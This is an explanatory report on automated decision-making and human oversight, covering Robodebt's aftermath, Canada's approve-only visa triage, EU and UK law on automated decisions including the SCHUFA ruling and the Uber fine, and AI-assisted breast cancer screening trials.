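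The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, but the framework still did not exist in late 2026. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In September 2026 the department was still consulting, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

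Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill that month. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk decisions and give those affected a right to fast review. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, lists the bill as still before parliament. According to the page's summary, the bill would also generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements.

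That last rule would not have stopped Robodebt, because working out what someone earned in a fortnight involves no discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) is more relevant, because it says that a system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express authority from parliament. But the guidance is for officials who are preparing a new law, and Robodebt's officials told Cabinet that they didn't need one. The Royal Commission therefore also recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it requires a change in the law and include any legal advice on this. The anti-corruption investigators report that the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process.

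Other proposals would allow more automation. In August 2026 parliament passed a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. Feedbagel's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* quotes a clause in the proposed bill that expressly allowed automation of decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement. Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sacher had objected in June that the bill had too few safeguards. They wanted it to specify which decisions are safe to automate.

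Automated welfare penalties are also returning. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the employment department confirmed it would resume some of the most severe penalties the following week. The department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. It promised software changes and better staff training, but welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

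## Automatic approval without automatic refusal in Canadian visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) lets software approve some visa applications, or parts of them, but never refuse one. If the software can't establish that someone qualifies, an officer examines the file, whereas under Robodebt a computer could raise a debt when evidence was missing. An applicant whose file goes to an officer may still wait longer, or the officer may wonder why the software didn't approve it.

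Most applications raise two questions. Eligibility is about the requirements of the particular programme, such as whether a visitor can pay for the trip and will leave at the end of it. Admissibility is about whether Canada should keep the person out for reasons such as crime, security or health. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists what software may settle for each type of application. Some examples:

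| Application | What software can settle | Who made the rules | What officers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic travel authorisation | Everything, for some applications | Officers | The other applications, and every refusal |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine, a temporary scheme | Everything, for some applications | Officers | The other applications, and every refusal |
| Visitor visa from abroad | Eligibility in routine cases | Officers, with data analysis | Other eligibility questions, admissibility and the final decision |
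| Work permit extension | Eligibility in routine cases | Officers | Other eligibility questions, admissibility and the final decision |
| Privately sponsored refugee | The sponsor's part in routine cases | Officers | Everything about the refugee, and the final decision |
| Study permit, sorting tool | Nothing, it only assigns files to officers | Officers | Everything |

The electronic travel authorisation is a light check on people who don't need a visa, which helps explain why officers could write rules for the whole decision. Within a single sponsored refugee application, software can clear the Canadian sponsor, but an officer still has to assess the refugee.

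### From past decisions to rules for visitor visas

IRCC started with online visitor visa applications from China. The first automated rules, called the "Officer Rules", came into use in April 2018, according to Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on records released under access-to-information law. Applications from India followed the same year. In January 2022 the department updated both models and added a third for the rest of the world, according to its 2026 briefing note for the minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*.

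The system combines rules written by experienced officers with a model trained on past applications. According to a submission to parliament by Bellissimo Law Group, the officers' rules first remove cases that are clearly complex, and the model then sorts the rest into low, medium and high complexity.

The model is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. A hypothetical tree might ask whether the applicant has been to Canada before, then whether they left on time, then whether they still have the same job. The computer picks the questions that best separate the applications officers approved from the ones they refused. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, summarises a review of the method by Canada's National Research Council. One difficulty was that refusals made up a fairly small share of the data. If officers refuse 10% of applications,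 a tree that approves everybody agrees with them 90% of the time, even though it is useless. To give refusals more weight, the developers left out some of the approved applications during training.

The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. IRCC kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain. The reviewers also endorsed retraining the models every three months, which should help when the mix of applicants changes.

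But the tree can learn only what officers decided, because refused visitors, like refused borrowers, never get the chance to show that they would have complied. If officers used to be too suspicious of young single applicants, the tree will probably classify few of them as routine and send the rest to officers who may share the suspicion. Bellissimo Law Group raised this concern about past bias. IRCC reviews the rules for discriminatory effects, but Das and colleagues found that its published assessment mentions tests concerning gender and contains little about nationality or wealth.

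The example of routine cases that IRCC (2022) gives is applications from certain people whom Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years. A past approval is sensible evidence because an officer has already assessed the person once, but an honest first-time visitor can't qualify this way.

### What the officer sees

Suppose two women want to visit relatives in Toronto. The first had a visa five years ago, and the software approves her eligibility. An officer then checks whether she is admissible and makes the final decision, and can reconsider her eligibility if something looks wrong. The second has never been to Canada and the software doesn't approve her, so an officer assesses everything. Das and colleagues report that neither officer learns which rules the software used or what its analysis found.

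The system had handled more than a million applications by January 2022. The department often says that it makes routine files 87% faster, but IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) makes clear that the figure covers only the eligibility check. If that check used to take ten minutes and the admissibility check takes five, the total for a routine file falls from 15 minutes to 6.3, a saving of 58%. If 400 of every 1,000 files are routine, officers save 58 hours, or almost six minutes for each of the other 600 files. Whether those 600 applicants benefit depends on how the department uses the saved time.

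To check quality, the department sends a percentage of the automatically approved files to people for a full review, according to IRCC's May 2022 version of the same briefing. This works like the random audit in the loan pipeline. The published assessment also lists bias tests, audit trails and a log of officers' overrides. But Das and colleagues point out that the assessment repeatedly describes such material as not publicly available, so outsiders largely cannot check the system's accuracy.

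The National Research Council's review is public, but it dates from 2018, four years before IRCC extended the system worldwide. IRCC warns in *Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that the review doesn't cover everything later federal rules require.

### Study permit extensions

In November 2025 IRCC published its assessment of a similar tool for students in Canada who want to extend their study permits. Extensions were taking 162 days on average, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada’s New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). The tool, also a decision tree, examines every extension application. It can approve eligibility in routine cases, and officers do the rest.

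IRCC trained the decision tree only on data from 2024 onwards, because the rules for foreign students changed considerably in December 2023 and January 2024. This left fewer training examples, but a tree trained on older files could have approved students under rules that no longer applied.

The assessment defines a routine application as one that meets all the requirements that involve no discretion. But IRCC acknowledged in the same assessment that the tool's work involves "judgment or discretion". Both can be true if officers used judgement to decide which combinations of facts are safe enough to approve without a closer look. For example, somebody had to decide when a student's letter of acceptance is enough, even though checking that the letter is there takes no discretion.

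The department plans to compare the tool's approvals with officers' decisions and to check whether error rates differ between groups. Immigration News Canada says a mistake would probably mean only a delay, because the tool would send a routine file to an officer. But the tool could also approve a student who doesn't qualify, and an officer checking for crime and security risks might have no reason to notice.

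### What Canada's directive requires

Federal departments have to follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The one for visitor visas had 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The answers earn points, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the score into one of four impact levels. In the directive's 2024 text, the levels have these consequences:

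| Level | Expected impact | Must a person take part? | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | No | None | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | No | Documentation | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | Yes, at specific points and for the final decision | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
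| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Yes, at specific points and for the final decision | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government has since been revising the directive. GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a wiki for public servants, gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date.

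IRCC placed both the visitor visa system and the study permit tool at level II, where the directive does not require a person to take part. Canada's immigration act also allows automated systems to make decisions. The promise that only officers refuse applications therefore seems to rest mainly on the department's own policy, which would be easier to change than a statute. German law, by contrast, requires a specific legal provision before most authorities can fully automate a decision.

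Das and colleagues note that IRCC rated the visitor visa system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only approvals. That is reasonable if the question is what the software decides, but it leaves out what happens to the people the software doesn't approve.

According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that only scores or summarises a case, even if an officer makes the final decision. It doesn't cover software that applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. It also doesn't cover systems built before April 2020, unless a department changes them significantly. As a result, the electronic travel authorisation, which software can approve without an officer, has no impact assessment.

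It is less clear whether sorting tools are covered. IRCC considers an assessment unnecessary for several tools that assign files using officers' rules, because these tools neither make nor recommend a decision. According to the guide, sorting by complexity is covered if a machine defines the criteria, but sorting by legal criteria that need no judgement is not. Criteria that officers wrote from experience fall between these two cases, though another part of the guide indicates that systems using them could be covered.

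### Waiting longer without being refused

The earlier cost calculation favoured automating only approvals, but it left out that people whose cases go to an officer may wait longer.

Canada's auditors looked for this in a tool for people applying to stay as the spouse or partner of someone in Canada. Since April 2021 it has passed some couples on eligibility and sent the rest to officers. The department was supposed to use the time saved to speed up the other files as well, so that waiting times stayed roughly equal. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence*, published in October 2023, gives these results:

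| Eligibility assessed by | Average time to a decision | Share of applications finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 7.7 months | 67% |
| An officer | 9.5 months | 51% |

The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea were more likely to get automatic approval and had shorter waits than average. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that IRCC knew the manual cases were taking longer but had no plan to reduce the gap.

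The difference of 1.8 months doesn't measure the harm done by the tool, because complex files would take longer anyway. The auditors acknowledged that conditions in some countries make files more complex, but criticised the department for not examining how much of the delay this explained. The department could estimate this by comparing the manual cases with similar ones from before April 2021, or by taking a random sample of files that the tool would approve and putting them through the ordinary queue.

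Automatic approval could make the manual cases wait longer than they did before. Canada sets annual targets for new permanent residents, and the auditors describe officers as finalising a fixed number of applications each year. Suppose 120 couples qualify, half of them through the tool, and there are places for 100. If officers take the files in order of arrival, about ten couples from each group will have to wait until next year. If they finish the automatically approved files first, all 20 who wait will come from the manual group. Nobody will have refused these couples, but the automatic approvals will have delayed about ten of them. Making final decisions in order of application would prevent this, but some couples whose files are ready would have to wait longer.

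In testimony to parliament in December 2023, the audit office confirmed that the department had followed the directive, but added that only applicants who met the tool's criteria had benefited from faster processing (openparliament.ca, 2023). The directive can therefore work as written even when the tool does not deliver what the department promised.

IRCC agreed to monitor waiting times and move staff once it had done more analysis. But it wrote in its *Responses to the OAG's Report on Permanent Residents* (2024) that full alignment was "not expected nor possible", because the manual cases tend to be more complex and need more documents and checks. That is probably right in general, but it leaves unclear how much of a Haitian couple's wait came from the complexity of their case and how much from the department's choice of which files to finish first.

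### What an officer can infer

IRCC hides the software's analysis from officers, but an officer who has to assess an applicant's eligibility can usually work out that the software didn't approve the application. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants should be refused, and the software approves 500 people, including 10 of those 200. Officers assess the other 500, of whom 190 should be refused, so the proportion who should be refused is 38%, up from 20% among all applicants. An officer may notice the higher share of weak applications and start to read each file with more suspicion, although no particular applicant has done anything to justify it.

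The department trains officers not to treat a missing approval as a reason to refuse. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for work permits adds that the groups into which the tool sorts files give officers no guidance on risk. Meurrens on Immigration still suspects that knowing a file's group could sway an officer. This could happen even if the officer doesn't believe the software is always right, which makes it a subtler problem than ordinary automation bias.

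Mixing in files from the quality check might help if officers can't recognise them. But returning 10% of the 500 approved files to the pile would lower the share of applicants who should be refused only from 38% to about 35%. A better test would give two groups of officers the same borderline files and let only one group believe that the software had already looked at them.

Since 2023 IRCC has also used a machine-learning tool to find patterns in past cases of confirmed fraud, and staff use these patterns to pick out applications for extra checks. The tool can't refuse anybody, and the department doesn't share its results directly with the officer who decides. But when an application is picked out, software has helped to put the applicant at a disadvantage, even if a person makes the refusal.

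Officers also use Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays application details in one view. IRCC says Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers who rely on the condensed version may miss evidence in the full file, and have pointed to generic refusal letters. Requiring a person to make every refusal protects applicants less if that person has seen only the condensed version.

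### The Toronto study

Das and colleagues compared the department's account of the visitor visa system with applicants' experiences. They coded the impact assessment and the 2018 review for material on official procedure, human discretion and the algorithm. They then collected 3,227 posts, the earliest from June 2021, from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. A program grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters. The researchers closely read the three clusters specifically about visitor visas, which contained about 5% of the posts.

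They describe three asymmetries between the department and applicants:

- The epistemic asymmetry is about knowledge. Auditors can follow a decision tree, but applicants have to guess what went wrong. One post described a traveller who declared C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover and received a refusal for insufficient funds.
- The jurisdictional asymmetry is about where people stand in the world. The official documents emphasise uniform procedures, while applicants ask whether their passport, an American visa or the office handling the file will affect the result.
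- The temporal-relational asymmetry is about time and family. A delay or refusal that the department classes as moderate and reversible can mean that a woman's parents miss the birth of her child.

The study is good evidence that publishing an assessment doesn't make decisions understandable to the people they affect, but much weaker evidence about what the software does. About 160 posts from people who chose to write on Reddit can't show how common a problem is, and Das and colleagues don't treat them as representative. A post also can't show whether a delay came from the sorting tool, a shortage of officers or a missing document. The stopover refusal came from an officer, so making the decision tree public would not have explained it, and the traveller needed a better letter from the officer.

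New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports the department's reply. IRCC said that officers assess every application "fairly and consistently… regardless of country of origin", and that its tools are "primarily rules-based", work under human oversight and do not make or alter decisions. The claim that the tools do not make decisions is hard to reconcile with the department's own table, in which software makes the final approval decision on some travel authorisations. The auditors found in 2023 that IRCC didn't track processing times or backlogs for permanent residence by citizenship, so it could not have known then whether applicants from different countries were waiting equally long.

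## When European law treats a decision as automated

Canada's visa department chose to leave refusals to people and could change that policy. In the European Union, an organisation that lets software alone refuse somebody a loan or a job may be breaking the law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), restricts such decisions. It applies only if no person took a real part, so regulators and courts have had to work out what a human reviewer must do for a decision to fall outside it.

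### What Article 22 restricts

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces Europe's limits on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the regulation's preamble gives two examples: automatically refusing an online credit application, and recruiting online without any human intervention.

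The article doesn't mention AI. A program that only divides a year's income by 26, as Robodebt's did, counts as automated processing just as a language model does.

There are three exceptions. Software alone may decide if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, as German law aims to do for tax assessments;
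- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must set the safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest grounded in law.

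The word "necessary" is very open to interpretation. An online lender can argue that it couldn't offer a loan within a minute if a person had to read each application. But banks lent money long before they had software, so it is hard to call automation necessary for the loan itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the new text would let an organisation automate a decision even if a person could have made it, which would largely settle the argument in the lender's favour.

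The proposal would also affect a dispute about the word "right" in Article 22. If the article only grants a right, an organisation might automate a decision until somebody objects. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, rejected this reading in its 2017 guidelines and treated the article as a prohibition. The difference matters in practice because people can't invoke a right they don't know about, and a Dutch survey published in 2026 found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

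Under the same guidelines, an organisation can't avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Human involvement has to be meaningful rather than a token review. If reviewers confirm every score without examining the cases, the organisation is still making automated decisions.

### When a score is the decision

In the case behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to OQ, a German woman, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that sells credit scores. In 2018 she asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

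The regional data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Wiesbaden court was worried that OQ could ask both SCHUFA and the lender about the score without either explaining how it was calculated. Anyone subject to an automated decision can ask the organisation that made it for meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information. The lender would have to, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

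The CJEU accepted this argument. It warned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumventing Article 22 (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). It also relied on how banks behaved, observing that a low score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

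This did not ban credit scores, but it meant that a credit agency also needs one of the exceptions. As the data protection lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duty to comply no longer rests on the lender alone. The obvious exception for SCHUFA was authorisation by national law, and Germany had a provision on scoring. But the Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision was enough, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

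According to Rijo, the CJEU held in a second ruling, in February 2025, that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that considers some of this a trade secret must put that claim before the regulator or a court rather than refuse to answer.

The SCHUFA ruling arguably replaced a clear test with one that is hard to prove has been met. The paperwork usually shows who took the formal decision, but not how strongly that person drew on a score. Suppose two banks buy the same score from a credit agency. Officers at the first bank refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and officers at the second refuse 70. The score is probably an automated decision at the first bank and probably not at the second, although the agency did the same work for both. The agency may not know either figure, and an applicant knows only about their own refusal.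 Even 98 refusals wouldn't prove much, because careful officers who read every file might agree with an accurate score that often.

The objection is right that proof is difficult, but the old test was clear only as long as nobody tried to evade it. A bank could have escaped Article 22 by paying someone to click "refuse", and regulators already had to check what the reviewer actually did to rule out token reviews. The ruling extends the same enquiry to the company that supplies the score.

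It also affects approve-only automation. If officers refused nearly everyone the software had not approved, a court could ask whether the software had in effect made the refusals, even though a person signed each one.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

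The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, gives slightly more detail on the types of deactivation. Sterling reports Uber's side in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, written for Reuters, which saw the decision.

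| Reason for blocking the account | How long | The authority's finding | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as unnecessary detours | Temporarily | No human involvement | Such suspensions were usually brief, and none became permanent without human review |
| Low customer ratings | Temporarily | No human involvement | Drivers can dispute suspensions |
| Persistently low customer ratings | Permanently | No human involvement | Uber never automated permanent deactivation |

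The authority found that Uber had no human reviews of the decisions, not that its reviews were too superficial. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a compliance company's commentary, takes the case as a sign that regulators are shifting their focus from whether a person is involved to whether the review is effective. The findings made public so far hardly support that, because they don't specify how thorough a review would have had to be.

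For permanent deactivation, the dispute is about the facts. Uber's spokesperson said that its policies include human reviews, but Paganini (2026) notes in *When the Algorithm Fires You* that the appeal will have to establish whether these protections already existed during the period in question. The authority had not published the full decision when Kaamel wrote, and its announcement didn't show how it had weighed the evidence on this point or whether Uber had relied on one of the exceptions.

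For temporary suspensions, Uber's argument is more about how much they affected drivers. If a driver earns €150 a day through the app, a one-hour suspension might cost €20 and a five-day one would cost €750. Article 22 covers a suspension only if its effect is significant, and the regulation doesn't specify how large a loss has to be to count. The authority considered that drivers lost their income from Uber for as long as the block lasted.

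A suspension imposed by software is still an automated decision even if the person affected can dispute it afterwards. If software blocks a driver on Monday and an employee restores the account on Thursday, the driver has lost three days' income through a decision no person made. Article 22 requires human intervention after the event as a safeguard for some permitted automated decisions. An organisation that wants to stay outside the article needs a person to decide before the block takes effect.

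The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the reasons for its automated decisions for them to understand and challenge those decisions (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*). A driver who learns only that their account is suspended for "fraud" doesn't know to explain that they took a detour because a road was closed.

Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and every suspension for suspected fraud. It also has limited bearing on the size of the fine, which the authority calculated from Uber's worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or €1.78 billion, and Uber's fine was about 1.85%.

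Uber has appealed. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported there was no final court decision, and Newman expects the appeals could take several years.

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets a stricter rule for platform companies. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to Kaamel, the platform must also give reasons and, in principle, answer a request for review in writing within two weeks.

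### Britain's different default

Britain kept the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22, the provision on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo dates the change to 5 February 2026.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| When is a decision automated? | When it is "based solely on automated processing" | When there is "no meaningful human involvement" |
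| May software alone make a significant decision? | Only under one of three exceptions | Generally yes, with safeguards |
| What if the decision uses sensitive data? | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest where a contract or the law also requires the decision or the law authorises it |
| What must the person get? | Under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |
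| Can ministers define human involvement? | Article 22 gives no such power | Yes, by regulations that parliament approves |

The safeguards in Article 22C don't require a person to act before the decision takes effect. A British company could therefore block a driver automatically, tell the driver and have an employee review the case if the driver objects. A company in the EU could do the same only under one of the three exceptions.

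Britain has put the word "meaningful" into the law itself, whereas in the EU it comes from guidelines. The new articles do little to define it, and require only that anyone assessing human involvement consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A minister could later specify that, for example, a review without access to the file doesn't count, but could also use the same power to accept fairly light reviews.

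### Human oversight in the AI Act

The GDPR's test is whether a person took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow a person to oversee them properly. High-risk systems include many of those used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking.

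The duties for high-risk AI systems will apply even when a person makes the final decision, so a company can't avoid them by adding a reviewer. They don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The European Data Protection Board plans a 2027 action on recruitment, so regulators may examine hiring software under the GDPR before Article 14 of the AI Act takes effect.

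### What an organisation should be able to show

None of these texts contains a complete test of meaningful human involvement, but a designer can put one together from what they state and what they seem to imply.

| What to show | What the law or regulators state | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to depart from the score | The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive require it. For Article 22, it comes from regulators' guidelines | Reviewers shouldn't need a manager's permission for each departure |
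| Information beyond the score | The guidelines expect a reviewer to examine the data behind the case | Reviewers should also be able to seek facts that the software never had |
| Enough time | None of the provisions described here sets a minimum | A review too short for reading the file isn't meaningful |
| A record of departures | The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they use data lawfully | An organisation that says its staff make the decisions should have evidence of them doing so |

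In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority went further, according to PPC Land. It argued that reviewers must also use their power to overrule the software when a case warrants it, so granting that power in a job description would not be enough.

Time is the easiest of the four to check. Suppose software flags 1,200 driver accounts a day and five employees review them for eight hours each. They have two minutes per account. If it takes ten minutes to look at the route and read the driver's explanation, they can properly examine 240 accounts, and the software is in effect deciding the other 960. The company could flag fewer accounts or hire more people. It could also leave accounts open until somebody has looked at them, which costs more when the suspicion of fraud is correct.

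A record of departures is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who never departs from the score may be careless, or the score may be very good. It helps if reviewers write down a provisional decision before they see the score. Suppose an officer reads 200 loan files and would approve 30 of them, then sees that all 200 have low scores and changes 24 of the 30 approvals to refusals. The final record shows 194 refusals, but not whether the score affected any of them. With the provisional decisions, the bank can see that the score changed the result for 24 people, and a regulator can ask what the officer learned from the score that justified the changes.

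## AI triage in breast cancer screening

Breast screening programmes can check their decisions much better than the bank in the last example, which can see that the score changed 24 decisions but may never learn whether the changes were right. If radiologists clear a woman's scan and she develops cancer before her next appointment, the case normally appears in a cancer registry. Researchers have therefore been able to measure what happens when AI takes over part of the reading, including in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

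### Ordinary double reading

Most organised screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If either finds it suspicious, radiologists usually discuss the scan and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests (*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a 2026 Norwegian study). The second reading takes a lot of time for the few extra cancers it finds. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that it adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. At the rate they assume, about 50 scans an hour, a radiologist would spend about 45 hours reading for each extra cancer.

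Nobody has managed to write rules for this work. A cancer can look like a small mass with spiky edges or a cluster of calcium specks, but so can harmless tissue, and radiologists learn to tell them apart by seeing thousands of scans. AI also learns from examples. The developers of Transpara, a commercial system, trained it on more than 200,000 examinations, including more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. Some of the examinations were earlier scans showing cancers that radiologists had missed. The software could therefore learn from radiologists' mistakes, whereas Canada's visa model could learn only what officers had decided.

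Later outcomes are still an imperfect way to score a reading. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the original scans of 119 women with interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between two screenings. For 82 of the women, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Also, some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, and doctors can't tell which ones.

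### Sweden's randomised trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers running the MASAI trial in southern Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The 342 scans that the software failed to analyse went through ordinary double reading.

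The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists read the scan without the marks before switching them on. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the software's risk score before they read the scans. They expected the radiologists to look harder at high-risk scans and to recall fewer women with low-risk ones. Showing the score first seems to invite automation bias, but the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the riskiest group, so they did not simply follow the software.

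Two later reports give the results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers the following two years.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
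|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is a very good result, and because the trial was randomised, differences between the groups screened are unlikely to explain it.

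The researchers did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although it may. The journal's press release, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reproduces, describes a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did.

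Screening with AI also found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Many of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may well have helped. Some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the early kind most likely to be harmless, than the group screened without AI. The next screening round should provide better evidence, because fewer cancers will be left to find if AI mostly found them early.

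The AI group's lead grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software, which is plausible. Chance probably also played a part, because the rate under ordinary reading fell from 5.1 per 1,000 among the first women to about 4.6 among the later ones (calculated by subtracting the interim counts from the final ones).

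The trial tested a package, so it can't show which part produced which benefit. The marks may have helped radiologists find the extra cancers, while the switch to one reader saved the time. A programme that adopted only single reading could miss more cancers. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

### Germany's safety net

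Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites and kept two readers for every scan. The software, made by Vara, tags scans that look clearly normal, which were 57% of the total. It also has a safety net for when a radiologist judges a scan normal but the software rates it as highly suspicious. An alert then shows the location of the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to confirm or change the verdict. Because the alert comes after the radiologist's own reading, it can't influence the first look.

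Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their verdict on 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also for cancers.

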